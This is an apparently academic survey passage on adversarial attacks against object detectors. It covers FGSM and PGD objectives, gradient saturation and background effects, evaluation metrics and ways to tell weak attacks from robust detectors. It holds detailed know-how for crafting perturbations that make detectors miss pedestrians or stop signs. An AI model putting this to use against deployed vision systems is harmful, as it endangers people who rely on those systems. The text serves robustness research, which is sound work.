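At least one published evaluation attacked the detector's entire output. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) attacked a YOLO detector through its output vector of box coordinates, object confidences and class confidences. They adapted the targeted attack on a classifier, which lowers the cross-entropy between the output and a wrong label. A detector has no such label, so they used a vector of the same length as the output, l, with 1/l in every position. They reasoned that this would drive every output towards zero, so that the detector would find nothing.

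Cross-entropy normally compares sets of probabilities that sum to 1, but the paper doesn't specify how the detector's output was normalized. If a softmax was applied to the whole vector, the gradient weights each output by its softmax value minus 1/l, where l is the number of outputs. The step then lowers the large outputs and raises the small ones, pulling them towards a common value that isn't necessarily zero. The formula also treats coordinates and confidences the same way.

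The attack still worked on digital images. Lu and colleagues attacked 100 photographs of stop signs that they had taken from a car. The detector found the sign in 30% of the clean images, in 8% after one FGSM step and in none after 20 smaller steps. When they cropped the photographs to the sign, the detection rate was 11% on clean images and 0% after one step. However, the perturbation limit was ε = 51 on the 0–255 scale, more than six times the common value of 8. They also didn't compare the attack with random noise of the same size or with another objective, so the results can't show how much of the drop came from the direction of the step.

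Lu and colleagues note that much of their objective comes from outputs unrelated to the stop sign. They suggest that future work attack only the sign's class confidence. This weakness affects the paper's main conclusion, that physical adversarial examples may pose little threat to moving cars. They printed the cropped signs and photographed them again. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 57% of the signs altered by FGSM and 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 29% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had no visible effect.

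As a control, Lu and colleagues computed perturbations for 30 other photographs by attacking a traffic-sign classifier using its ordinary loss, then tested the printed signs on the same YOLO detector. One-step perturbations lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. After printing, these perturbations harmed the detector more than those made for the detector itself. The whole-output objective may be part of the reason, but the two sets also came from different networks and photographs. Lu and colleagues attribute the stronger effect at 1.5 metres to the classifier attack's coarser patterns.

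Other work confirms that the choice of outputs in the loss affects what the attack damages. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) trained patches against YOLO with three losses, based on objectness, on class scores and on both together. Maps of the objectness in each grid cell and of the predicted classes showed that each loss harmed a different aspect of the output. But no published work seems to compare a whole-tensor objective with a score objective in a single step, using the same detector, images and budget, so the size of the effect in the four-pixel example is unmeasured in practice.

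### Background candidates

Removing the boxes from the objective leaves another imbalance, because nearly all candidates are background. Suppose a YOLO model produces 8,400 background candidates with scores near 0.001 and one candidate with a score of 0.9 for a real object. In a sum of scores, the weight on each logit is p(1 − p). This is about 0.001 for a background candidate and 0.09 for the object, but the background weights add up to 8.4. The total depends on the quantity that the attacker adds up:

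| Quantity to add up | Weight on one background logit | All 8,400 together | Weight on the object's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.001 | 8.4 | 0.09 |
| log p | 0.999 | 8,392 | 0.10 |
| Logit z | 1 | 8,400 | 1 |
| −log(1 − p) | 0.001 | 8.4 | 0.90 |
| p² | 0.000002 | 0.017 | 0.16 |

The background can outweigh the object by a factor of 93 when the objective is a sum of scores, but squaring the scores makes the object outweigh the background by a factor of almost 10.

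These totals describe the worst case, in which a pixel has the same effect on the logit of every background candidate. The background gradients then add up without cancelling, and if they oppose the object's gradient, the pixel moves the wrong way for hiding the object. If their signs are random instead, most of them cancel, and the typical background contribution to a sum of scores is 0.001 × √8,400, or about 0.09. This equals the object's weight, so the background would still reverse the step at many pixels.

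Two features of real attacks reduce the problem further. In a convolutional detector, a pixel mostly affects nearby candidates, so the pixels on a pedestrian have little influence on candidates in the sky. FGSM also limits the change to each pixel separately, so changing a sky pixel according to the background candidates' gradient doesn't reduce the change allowed on the pedestrian. The background candidates therefore interfere only at pixels that affect both them and the pedestrian's candidates. The vanishing attack of Chow and colleagues also includes every background candidate in its loss, yet ten steps of it brought YOLOv3's mAP close to zero. The background can dominate such a sum, but this doesn't always spoil the attack.

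*Focused Adversarial Attacks* (Cilloni, Walter and Fleming, 2022) examines the background scores of a real one-stage detector, RetinaNet. RetinaNet scores around 100,000 candidates for each of 80 classes, or about 8 million scores in total. On one example image, 99.98% of these were at or below 0.05, and most of the remaining 1,600 or so were still too low to survive the usual filters. Their attack therefore adds up only the scores above a threshold t and takes the FGSM step on that sum.

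They compared this focused attack with ordinary FGSM on 5,000 or so validation images from COCO, using t = 0.5. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* gives the following mAP figures for a single step, here in percent, with ε on the 0–1 scale:

| Detector | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | Focused, ε = 0.02 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Focused, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 34.5 | 28.8 | 8.1 | 19.8 | 6.5 |
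| SSD300 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.9 | 26.2 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 7.8 |

One focused step did more damage than ordinary FGSM in every case, and more than five steps of ordinary PGD in five of the six comparisons. On RetinaNet with ε = 0.02, ordinary FGSM lowered the detector's score by 5.7 points and the focused step lowered it by 26.4. The FGSM result alone would make RetinaNet look fairly robust at that budget.

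Removing the background may not explain the whole gap, because the paper doesn't state which loss its ordinary FGSM uses. If that loss is the sum of all scores, the table measures the effect of the background directly, but if it is a training loss, the table compares two quite different objectives. Five focused steps also reduced RetinaNet's mAP to 2.0 with ε = 0.02 but only to 7.4 with ε = 0.1, which is odd because every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. The printed algorithm adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the scores that the text proposes to minimize, but the results suggest that the actual code subtracts it.

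A threshold can also exclude too many scores. Cilloni and colleagues found that t = 0.5 often excluded every score on SSD300, which left a gradient of zero, so they used t = 0.1 for that detector. On PASCAL VOC, the focused step then lowered SSD300's mAP from 68.6 to 20.0, while ordinary FGSM lowered it to 56.4. The best threshold also depended on the number of steps. On 500 COCO images with Faster R-CNN, a single step worked best with t between 0.8 and 0.9, and five steps worked best with t near 0.5. A single step may benefit from concentrating on the few strongest candidates because it can't return to them later.

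Keeping a fixed number of candidates ensures that the selection is never empty. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) trains a patch that a detector should report as a chosen class, and its objective is the average of the 100 highest scores for that class. This leaves scores to differentiate even when an image has no confident detection. But if only ten candidates belong to an object, the other 90 come from the background. They would outweigh the object's ten if the objective used logits instead of scores.

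### Saturated scores

The factor p(1 − p) also reduces the weight on the detections that an attacker most needs to change. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian with a score of 0.99 and a bicycle with a score of 0.60. In a sum of scores, the weight on the pedestrian's logit is 0.0099 and the weight on the bicycle's is 0.24, about 24 times as much. At pixels where lowering the two scores requires opposite changes, the step will usually lower the bicycle's score.

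For a single candidate, the factor 1 − p matters only if it rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of a logit above about 17.3 rounds to exactly 1, so 1 − p and the gradient are both 0. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at a logit of about 8.3, or a score of 0.9998. Floating-point numbers are spaced far more finely near 0 than near 1, so a background score of 0.0001 keeps its gradient. A very confident detection can therefore drop out of the sum while thousands of background candidates stay in, and the step then depends only on the background.

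The best evidence that saturation can ruin an attack comes from image classifiers. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) examines the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class. When p is close to 1, the gradient of this loss is close to zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. In a test on 1,000 images, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 iterations of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss restored the gradient, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The division doesn't change the classifier's decisions, because the same class still has the highest logit. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a vulnerable model looks robust because its gradients misdirect the attack.

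Rounding can distort a gradient without reducing it to zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) identifies both underflow (the rounding of tiny numbers to zero) and ordinary rounding as reasons why attacks with cross-entropy overestimate robustness. Yu proposes a loss that scales the logits by a factor chosen to keep these errors small. On three standard small-image datasets, this loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy and several other losses.

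*Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini Batches May Be Detrimental* (2023) found that larger batches produced weaker adversarial images, and linked this to vanishing gradients. Averaging the loss over a batch of 64 divides each image's gradient by 64. In exact arithmetic, this would not change the images FGSM produces. In a computer, however, some gradient entries that were already tiny may become zero, and FGSM leaves those pixels unchanged. Summing the losses instead of averaging them avoids the division.

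An attacker can avoid the sigmoid's saturation by using logits, if the interface provides them. For a single candidate with a sigmoid score, this gives the same step without the rounding. For a sum over all candidates, it gives background candidates more influence on the step. Selecting the candidates first and then summing their logits avoids both problems. If the interface returns only scores, converting them back to logits restores the proportions between the candidates' gradients, but it can't recover the logit of a score that has already rounded to 1.

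### No gradient at the clean image

An attacker without annotations might simply try to move the output as far as possible from the clean output. With x as the clean image and x′ as the altered one, the objective could be the squared distance

S(x′) = (F₁(x′) − F₁(x))² + … + (Fₘ(x′) − Fₘ(x))²

The objective S = Σₖ(Fₖ(x′) − Fₖ(x))² is the sum of squared changes in the detector's outputs. Its gradient weights the gradient of each output k by 2(Fₖ(x′) − Fₖ(x)), which is zero for every output when x′ = x. The gradient of S is therefore zero at the clean image, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. PGD also stays at the clean image if it starts there, because every later step begins from the same point.

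Researchers met this problem in virtual adversarial training, a method that trains a classifier to give similar outputs for similar images, including images without labels. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, look for the small perturbation r that most changes the classifier's probabilities, as measured by a divergence D between the clean and the perturbed output. An earlier paper on the method, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), points out that the first derivative of D is zero at r = 0. It therefore uses the next term in the expansion:

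D ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest along the direction in which D curves most steeply, the dominant eigenvector of H. The method finds that direction as follows:

1. Choose a random direction d.
2. Move the image a very small distance ξ along d.
3. Compute the gradient of D at this point. Since the gradient at the clean image is zero, the result is approximately ξHd.
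4. Use the direction of this gradient as the new d, and repeat if necessary.

The approximation improves with each repetition, but Miyato and colleagues report that two forward and backward passes are enough to compute the gradient of their training objective.

An FGSM attacker can start from a random point near the clean image. This gives a usable gradient with one backward pass, but the starting point influences the direction of the step. In the four-pixel example, let S = (p − 0.90)². If the random start changes x₁ by −0.01, the score falls slightly, and raising S pushes it down further, to 0.45 at the end of the step. If the start changes x₁ by +0.01, the score rises slightly, and raising S pushes it up to 0.99. Half of all random starts would therefore make the detector more certain of the object the attacker wanted to hide.

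Soft labels cause the same problem. If the attacker uses the clean score q as the label, the cross-entropy is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and the weight on the logit is p − q. On the clean image p equals q, so the weight is zero and the step does nothing. Rounding the label to a hard pseudo-label of 1 makes the weight p − 1, which is −0.1 for a score of 0.9, so the step lowers the score.

Boxes have no equivalent of a hard label, so when the attacker uses the detector's own boxes as pseudo-labels, the localization loss compares each box with itself. In SSD, this loss is quadratic near zero error, so its gradient there is zero. Losses with a corner at zero error, such as the absolute difference or 1 − IoU, have no derivative there, and the computed gradient depends on how the software handles ties.

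The localization loss as a whole may still have a nonzero gradient. SSD and most YOLO models match several candidates to each box during training, and only the candidate that survived NMS agrees exactly with the pseudo-label. Its near-copies have small errors and therefore small gradients, but FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it still takes a full-sized step. This step pushes the near-copies further from the pseudo-label, while the reported box moves only because it depends on the same features. DETR-type models match one prediction to each object, so a smooth localization loss has zero gradient on the clean image if the pseudo-labels contain the matched boxes unchanged.

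An attacker using the total loss may not notice that the localization loss is inactive at the first step, because the classification loss still provides a gradient. That step then takes almost no account of the boxes. In PGD, the localization loss becomes active from the second step, so comparing FGSM with PGD on the same total loss also compares different mixtures of classification and localization.

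### A misread tensor

Objectives built from outputs depend on knowing what each number in the tensor means, and the order differs between detectors. Code written for older YOLO models often takes the fifth number of each candidate as its objectness. With 80 classes, the same position can hold four different things:

| Output | Fifth number | Sixth number onwards |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, decoded tensor | Objectness | 80 class scores |
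| Recent Ultralytics YOLO, decoded tensor | Score of the first class | Scores of the other 79 classes |
| Recent Ultralytics YOLO, raw tensor | One of 64 box numbers | 59 more box numbers, then 80 class logits |
| NMS-free list of detections | Confidence | Class number |

The code in the forum thread *YoloV8 Gradients of prediction scores w.r.t input imgs are NaN* correctly splits the raw tensor into box values and class scores. The number of box values is four times the `reg_max` setting.

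Suppose an attacker applies the older formula, objectness times the highest class score, to the decoded tensor of a recent model trained on COCO. The first class is "person", so the formula treats the "person" score as objectness and multiplies it by the highest score among the other classes. For a clear pedestrian, these scores might be 0.9 and 0.01, with a product of 0.009. The weight on the "person" logit is then 0.0009, and the weight on the other class's logit is 0.0089, so the step mainly lowers a score that was already negligible. The largest products come from candidates with moderate scores for both "person" and another class, such as a cyclist with 0.3 for "person" and 0.3 for "bicycle".

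On the NMS-free list, the formula multiplies each confidence by the class number. In COCO, "person" is number 0, so pedestrians have no weight. "Stop sign" is number 11, so it has 11 times the weight of "bicycle", which is number 1. In both cases, the program runs normally and returns an altered image.

MarshallCN's *FedAdv / attacks.py*, a file with FGSM and PGD code for Ultralytics detectors, contains two conflicting output layouts. The notes at the top describe four box numbers, an objectness score and then the class scores, with an attack that lowers the sum of all confidences. The function for that sum is commented out. The active code reads four box numbers followed directly by class scores, which suits YOLOv8, and its attack is meant to give objects a chosen wrong label.

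The old function would give no warning if someone reactivated it, because it only checks that the tensor's last dimension has at least six entries. YOLOv8's decoded tensor has 84 rows and 8,400 columns, one column per candidate. The old function is written for one row per candidate, so it would treat the fifth candidate's 84 numbers as objectness scores. Four of these are box values in pixels, and the function would multiply each by the largest corresponding value among the later candidates. The box values would then dominate the sum, as in the four-pixel example.

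The main term of the active objective pushes the chosen class's logit above every other by a margin. A second term, with a weight of 0.2, is a KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The code names this term's reference p_clean, but computes it from the current logits and detaches it from the gradient calculation. The term therefore compares the current probabilities with themselves, and its gradient is zero apart from rounding errors. This holds at every PGD step because the code recomputes the reference on each pass. Storing the reference from the clean image would give the term a nonzero gradient in later PGD steps, but not in FGSM, whose only step starts at the clean image.

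Background and saturation also cause problems when the code selects candidates. If the user supplies no boxes, the code applies a softmax to each candidate's class logits and keeps the 20 highest-ranked candidates. YOLOv8 computes each class score with a separate sigmoid, whereas a softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A pedestrian with a logit of 2.2 for "person" and −5 for the other 79 classes gets a softmax score of 0.94. A patch of background with −5 for one class and −13 for the rest gets 0.97 and ranks higher, although its sigmoid score is below 0.01.

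The code also clamps scores to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before converting them back to logits, so a score outside this range has no gradient. If the chosen wrong label's score starts below the lower limit, the step can only lower the score of the label the object already has.

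## When the objective and the reported score disagree

An FGSM step can follow an accurate gradient and lower its objective, yet leave the detector's reported accuracy unchanged or even improve it. The objective depends on the scores and boxes in one image, while reported accuracy usually depends on thresholds, the true objects and how detections rank across the whole test set.

### The order of the scores

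Suppose a test set contains three pedestrians, and a detector finds all three with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and reports nothing else. Precision is 1 at every level of recall, so the average precision (AP) is 1. An attacker halves each score to lower their sum. The detections keep their order, so AP is still 1 if the evaluation keeps detections with scores as low as 0.35. But a driving system that ignores detections with scores below 0.5 would miss all three pedestrians.

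*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that AP depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't indicate which threshold to use. Whoever deploys the detector has to choose one, and *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) treats the threshold as a configuration setting. An attack can therefore disable one system while another that runs the same detector with a lower threshold keeps working normally.

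False detections affect AP according to their rank:

| Detections | AP | Reported at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | 1 | 3 correct |
| Correct at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 | 1 | Nothing |
| False at 0.95, correct at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.75 | 3 correct, 1 false |
| Correct at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, 100 false at 0.6 | 1 | 3 correct, 100 false |

With the false detection at 0.95, precision goes from 0 to 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 as the evaluator moves down the ranking. Most benchmarks interpolate, replacing each precision with the highest one at the same or a greater recall. This gives 3/4 throughout, and an AP of 0.75. Some evaluations instead average the original precision values at the three correct detections, which gives 0.64 and makes the same attack look more damaging.

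The 100 false detections at 0.6 don't lower AP because they rank below correct detections of every pedestrian. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes this effect for any false detection that ranks below the last correct one. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives a similar example with ten objects and ten detections, one of them false. AP is 0.81 if the false detection ranks first and 0.9 if it ranks last. The effect is weaker in a large test set, because the evaluator ranks the detections from all images together. A false detection at 0.6 in one image then outranks a correct one at 0.5 in another.

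A step that lowers the attacker's objective can even raise AP. In the third row of the table, the false detection has the highest score, 0.95. If the attacker's objective is the highest confidence in the image and a step lowers this score to 0.10, the highest confidence becomes 0.9, the score of a correct detection. The objective has fallen by 0.05, as intended, but AP has risen from 0.75 to 1.

A small drop in the objective can cause a large drop in recall when scores are close to the threshold. If the objective is the sum of the detection scores and the three pedestrians in an image have scores of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, a step that lowers each score by 0.04 reduces the objective by only 8%. At a threshold of 0.5, the same step reduces recall from 1 to 0.

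AP can also stay the same when an attack damages the boxes. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) notes that improving the overlap of a correct detection doesn't change AP. Worsening it doesn't either, as long as the IoU stays above the threshold. Shifting a box 100 pixels wide by 30 pixels to the side lowers its IoU with the original to 0.54. If an attack on localization does this to every box in a test set where AP was 1, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 remains 1. The COCO benchmark averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The shifted boxes pass only the lowest, so the average is 0.1.

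### A fall in mean confidence

Papers and attack scripts sometimes report how much the detector's mean confidence fell. For an attack that lowers a sum of confidences, this shows whether the step reduced its objective. It doesn't establish that the attack succeeded, because halving all the scores can leave AP at 1, and lowering the score of a false detection can raise AP.

The mean also depends on which detections it includes. Suppose a detector finds two of three pedestrians, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. If altering the image makes it find the third as well, with a score of 0.4, the mean falls from 0.85 to 0.70, although the detector now works better. If an attack then hides the third pedestrian again, the mean rises back to 0.85.

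Averaging over all candidates instead of only the reported ones avoids this problem, but the background can then dominate the mean, as it can dominate a summed objective. In the earlier example of 8,400 background candidates at 0.001 and one real object at 0.9, the scores add up to 9.3. Halving only the background scores reduces the total to 5.1, so mean confidence falls by 45% while the object's score stays at 0.9.

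### Matching the metric to the objective

An attack with a specific aim needs a metric that measures whether it achieved that aim:

| Metric | Responds to | Can miss | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | Ranking, labels, boxes beyond the IoU limit | Uniform falls in score, low-ranked false detections | Attacks on the training loss, or with no particular failure in mind |
| Recall at a fixed threshold | Missed or mislabelled objects | False detections | Vanishing attacks that lower confidence or objectness |
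| Number of detections at a fixed threshold | Boxes that appear or disappear | Whether the boxes are correct | Floods of false objects, especially those meant to slow NMS |
| Mean confidence | Changes in the scores | Whether the reported objects change | Checking that a step lowered a confidence objective |
| Attack success rate | The event that defines success | All other effects | Attacks on a chosen object or with a chosen wrong label |

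For a vanishing attack, recall is most informative when it covers only the objects that the detector found in the clean image. Otherwise, objects the detector had already missed make the attack look stronger than it is. For an attack that adds false objects, the number of false detections is a better measure than the total number of detections, because the total can stay constant when false detections replace real ones.

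The attack success rate is hard to compare between papers because its definition varies so much. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that succeeds only if it removes every box in an image, so hiding four of five pedestrians gives a success rate of 0% on that image. Other definitions count images in which the chosen object gets the chosen wrong label, or objects that lose their correct boxes but keep a badly placed box with the right label.

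The term "false positive rate" has two meanings. Nguyen and colleagues divide false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives, but a detector has no obvious number of true negatives, since an image contains countless places where it correctly reports nothing. Other work divides false positives by all detections, which are easy to count.

### Separating wrong labels from lost objects

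Recall falls both when the detector misses a pedestrian and when it labels the pedestrian a bicycle, so a drop in recall could come from either a vanishing attack or a mislabelling attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini et al., 2026) addresses this with two additional metrics. It tests four digital attacks on seven COCO-trained detectors, using the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images and an IoU threshold of 0.5.

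**APloc** is the average precision after merging all classes into one, so a pedestrian labeled "bicycle" still counts as found if the box is good enough. The **classification success ratio (CSR)** is the fraction of all true objects for which the most confident detection with sufficient overlap has the right label.

If an attack relabels five of ten objects without changing their boxes, CSR falls from 1 to 0.5 and APloc stays at 1. If it makes the detector miss those five objects, both metrics fall to 0.5. CSR therefore doesn't measure classification alone, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of localization failures. Both metrics are needed to identify which kind of error occurred.

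These are the relative falls on YOLOv3, in percent:

| Attack | Failure sought | mAP | APloc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 30 | Wrong labels | 74.5 | 19.5 | 51.0 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | Wrong labels | 92.1 | 52.1 | 67.8 |
| OSFD | None in particular | 91.3 | 93.5 | 70.2 |
| PhantomSponges | False objects | 16.0 | 10.1 | 11.4 |

CAA and EBAD both compute their perturbations on several detectors, and CAA also exploits which objects usually appear together. OSFD distorts the features inside the network. PhantomSponges adds the same perturbation to every image to flood NMS with candidates.

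CAA and OSFD look almost the same by mAP alone, but APloc shows that OSFD damages localization far more. After OSFD, YOLOv3 still gave about 26% of the true objects a correct box and label, but APloc was only 5.2%. Many false detections must therefore have ranked above the correct ones. None of the three metrics measures the main aim of PhantomSponges, which is to slow the detector down, so a drop of 16% in mAP doesn't mean that it failed.

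The extra metrics also help to interpret defences. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on clean PASCAL VOC images and attacked it with EBAD at ε = 10. Its mAP was 48.7, compared with 22.0 without the extra training. CSR rose from 42.1 to 60.9, but APloc only from 64.7 to 65.6. The detector had become better at labelling objects in attacked images but almost no better at finding them.

Training on one kind of attack also left the detector vulnerable to another. A YOLOv3 trained on OSFD images had an mAP of 53.5 against EBAD at ε = 50. Replacing a quarter of the training images with EBAD images raised this to 64.8, while mAP against OSFD barely changed, from 69.1 to 68.9.

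### The size of the perturbation

An attack's score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the image changed, and ε doesn't always measure that. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, EBAD kept every pixel within ε of its original value. CAA applies ε to each step instead, so its largest pixel change averaged 43.5 with ε = 10 on the 0–255 scale. OSFD's largest change was 7 with ε = 5.

The largest pixel change is also a poor guide to what people see, so Winter and colleagues measure the L2 norm and LPIPS as well. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. LPIPS compares the features that an image classifier computes from the clean and the altered image, and a higher value means a more visible difference. OSFD had the smallest maximum change in the benchmark, but its LPIPS on YOLOv3 was 0.20, compared with 0.11 for EBAD at ε = 10. At ε = 50, EBAD reached 0.62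 and visibly distorted the images. The researchers' informal impression was that perturbations with an LPIPS below 0.2 were hard to see and those above 0.3 left visible artifacts, but they did not test this with viewers.

An FGSM image and an image from a repeated attack can share the same budget ε but differ in how visible the perturbation is. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, so apart from clipping, it has the largest L2 norm that the budget allows. A colour image of 500 by 375 pixels, a common size in PASCAL VOC, has 562,500 pixel values, so ε = 10 gives an L2 norm of 10 × √562,500, or 7,500. EBAD, a repeated attack, had an average L2 norm of 4,224 at the same ε.

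The evaluator must score the same image that the attack produced. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG, the attack on transformer detectors described earlier, against DETR with a maximum change of 30. AFOG resizes each image before attacking it. DETR's mAP on the attacked images was 13.2 at that size, but 66.6 after they returned the images to their original dimensions. The objective was the same in both cases, and only the resizing differed.

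### Transfer to transformer detectors

Winter and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made on one detector harm others. They conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors, mainly because of the results for DINO, a successor to DETR. DINO uses Swin-L, a large transformer, as its backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The table gives the relative fall in mAP, in percent, with ε = 30 for CAA and EBAD:

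| Detector attacked | Backbone | CAA | EBAD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | Convolutional | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| DETR | Convolutional | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Transformer (Swin-T) | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 (not a transfer) |
| DINO | Transformer (Swin-L) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 |

DINO is clearly the hardest target, but the table doesn't show that transformer detectors are harder to attack in general. DETR is also a transformer detector, and it lost about 90% of its mAP to OSFD and more than half to the other two attacks. YOLOX, which has no transformer, resisted CAA and EBAD better than DETR did. DINO's resistance may come from its backbone, its size or its training, and the benchmark doesn't separate these. The perturbations that harmed DINO most came from Mask R-CNN, the only source with a similar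 backbone, which suggests that the backbone contributes.

Winter and colleagues did not compute perturbations on DINO itself, so their DINO results measure only its resistance to transferred attacks. An attacker with DINO's weights could use the gradient of its own outputs and might do much more damage. The benchmark also includes no single-step or vanishing attacks.

### Detections that remain but are wrong

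Counting detections can be as misleading as averaging their confidences. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) describes how EMS-YOLO loses nearly all its accuracy under attack while still outputting most of its usual number of boxes. EMS-YOLO is a spiking neural network, whose units exchange binary pulses over several time steps instead of continuous values.

The attack minimizes the sum of confidences over all output cells with ten steps of PGD. Kang and Baek measured the result on 1,000 COCO images in two ways. The detection rate reduction (DRR) is the percentage by which the number of reported detections falls. The quality corruption index (QCI) compares this with the loss of accuracy:

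QCI = relative fall in mAP (%) − DRR (%)

A QCI near zero means that accuracy and the number of detections fall together, which Kang and Baek call suppression. A high positive QCI with a low DRR means that the detections remain but are mostly wrong, a failure they call quality corruption. The results, with ε on the 0–255 scale, were:

| Detector | ε | DRR (%) | Relative fall in mAP (%) | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
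| EMS-YOLO | 2 | 75.4 | 59.1 | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | 4 | 72.2 | 81.0 | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO | 8 | 29.0 | 92.0 | +63.0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8 | 99.6 | 95.9 | −3.7 |

At ε = 8, EMS-YOLO's mAP fell from 0.528 to 0.042, but the detector still reported 71% as many boxes as before, though not necessarily the same ones. In one example image, it found five objects before the attack and reported five boxes afterwards, all in places with no object. YOLOv3-tiny, a conventional detector whose final-layer design EMS-YOLO uses, reported almost nothing.

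The two halves of the QCI use different thresholds. DRR counts detections with scores of at least 0.25, while mAP includes scores down to 0.001. If an attack lowered every score to below 0.25 without changing their order or pushing any below 0.001, DRR would be 100%, mAP would stay the same and QCI would be −100. A negative QCI, like the one at ε = 2, may partly reflect this difference in thresholds.

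The large positive value at ε = 8 depends heavily on how well the attack minimizes its objective. With 100 steps of PGD instead of ten, QCI fell to +5.6. With APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, it was +0.4 and DRR was 89.0%. Kang and Baek see this as a property of the detector and reject gradient masking as the explanation. But an effective vanishing attack should remove at least as many detections at ε = 8 as at ε = 2. The ten-step attack removed far fewer, which suggests that it was a poor vanishing attack that did its damage in another way. However, the objective sums confidences rather than counting boxes, so it can fall without the number of boxes falling.

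Of the four spiking detectors that Kang and Baek tested, only EMS-YOLO showed quality corruption. The other three lost most of their detections, as did the conventional detectors. EMS-YOLO was also the only one of the four that met all the study's criteria for running on specialized low-power chips, but one model isn't enough to tell whether those properties cause the failure. The study doesn't report a single-step attack either, so it's unknown whether FGSM would have the same effect.

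A test of defences on EMS-YOLO shows how much the choice of metric can matter. Kang and Baek filtered the attacked images in ten ways, including JPEG compression. In that run, DRR rose from 31.5% without a filter to between 58% and 75% with one, so every filter made the attack more damaging as measured by the number of detections. But with JPEG compression, mAP under attack was 0.249, about six times the 0.042 measured without a filter in the main experiment.

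## Telling a weak attack from a robust detector

If an object detector still works after one FGSM step, either the detector is robust or the attack was weak. The attack may have been weak because the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to what happens a distance ε away, or because the attack's objective had little to do with the detections. A few extra experiments can usually distinguish these explanations. Researchers developed most of these experiments for image classifiers, after many published defences turned out not to work.

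### What one failed step proves

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack shows that a defence fails, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Any single attack therefore gives only an upper limit on robustness. If a detector has an mAP of 50 after a single-step attack, a better attack with the same budget may bring it down to 5.

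*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises against using FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation. FGSM's inventors wanted to show that networks behave almost linearly, and many defences stop it almost completely without stopping stronger attacks. A network trained on weak adversarial images can learn to distort its gradients around each image, so that a single step no longer produces an effective attack.

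A single gradient step can fail by overshooting the peak of the loss. Suppose that changing one pixel value by d raises the loss by 10d − 200d². The slope at the clean image is 10, so the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.5 for a step of ε = 0.05. But the loss peaks at d = 0.025 and returns to its original value at d = 0.05.

| Attack | Values of d | Final rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
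| One step, ε = 0.05 | 0, 0.05 | 0 |
| PGD with steps of 0.05 | 0, 0.05, 0, 0.05, … | 0 |
| PGD with steps of 0.0125 | 0, 0.0125, 0.025 | 0.125 |
| One step, ε = 0.025 | 0, 0.025 | 0.125 |

PGD with full-sized steps fails too, because it jumps back and forth over the peak.

Dong and colleagues reported that RobustDet, their defended SSD, had an mAP of 41.5 under attacks on the classification loss. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, repeated the test with the released code and weights and the same ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They changed only the PGD step size, from ε to ε/4, and the mAP fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of a standard SSD under the same attack. They found that RobustDet's network for recognizing adversarial images works only for large perturbations, so several small updates get past it.

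For adversarial training, the same re-evaluation did not reproduce the large lead that Zhang and Wang had reported for their selection method over plain training on the total loss. Under an attack with 20 steps of size ε/4 on the classification loss, an SSD trained by their method scored 19.6, compared with 20.7 for the total loss and 21.0 for the class-aware method. All three models were still far more robust than a standard SSD, so their robustness was real, unlike RobustDet's.

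### Checking the gradient and the objective

The first check is to print the gradient. Every entry should be finite, and few should be exactly zero. If all are zero, the program may have disconnected the output from the image in the gradient computation, the scores may have saturated, or the objective may be flat at the clean image, which happens when it is the squared distance from the clean output.

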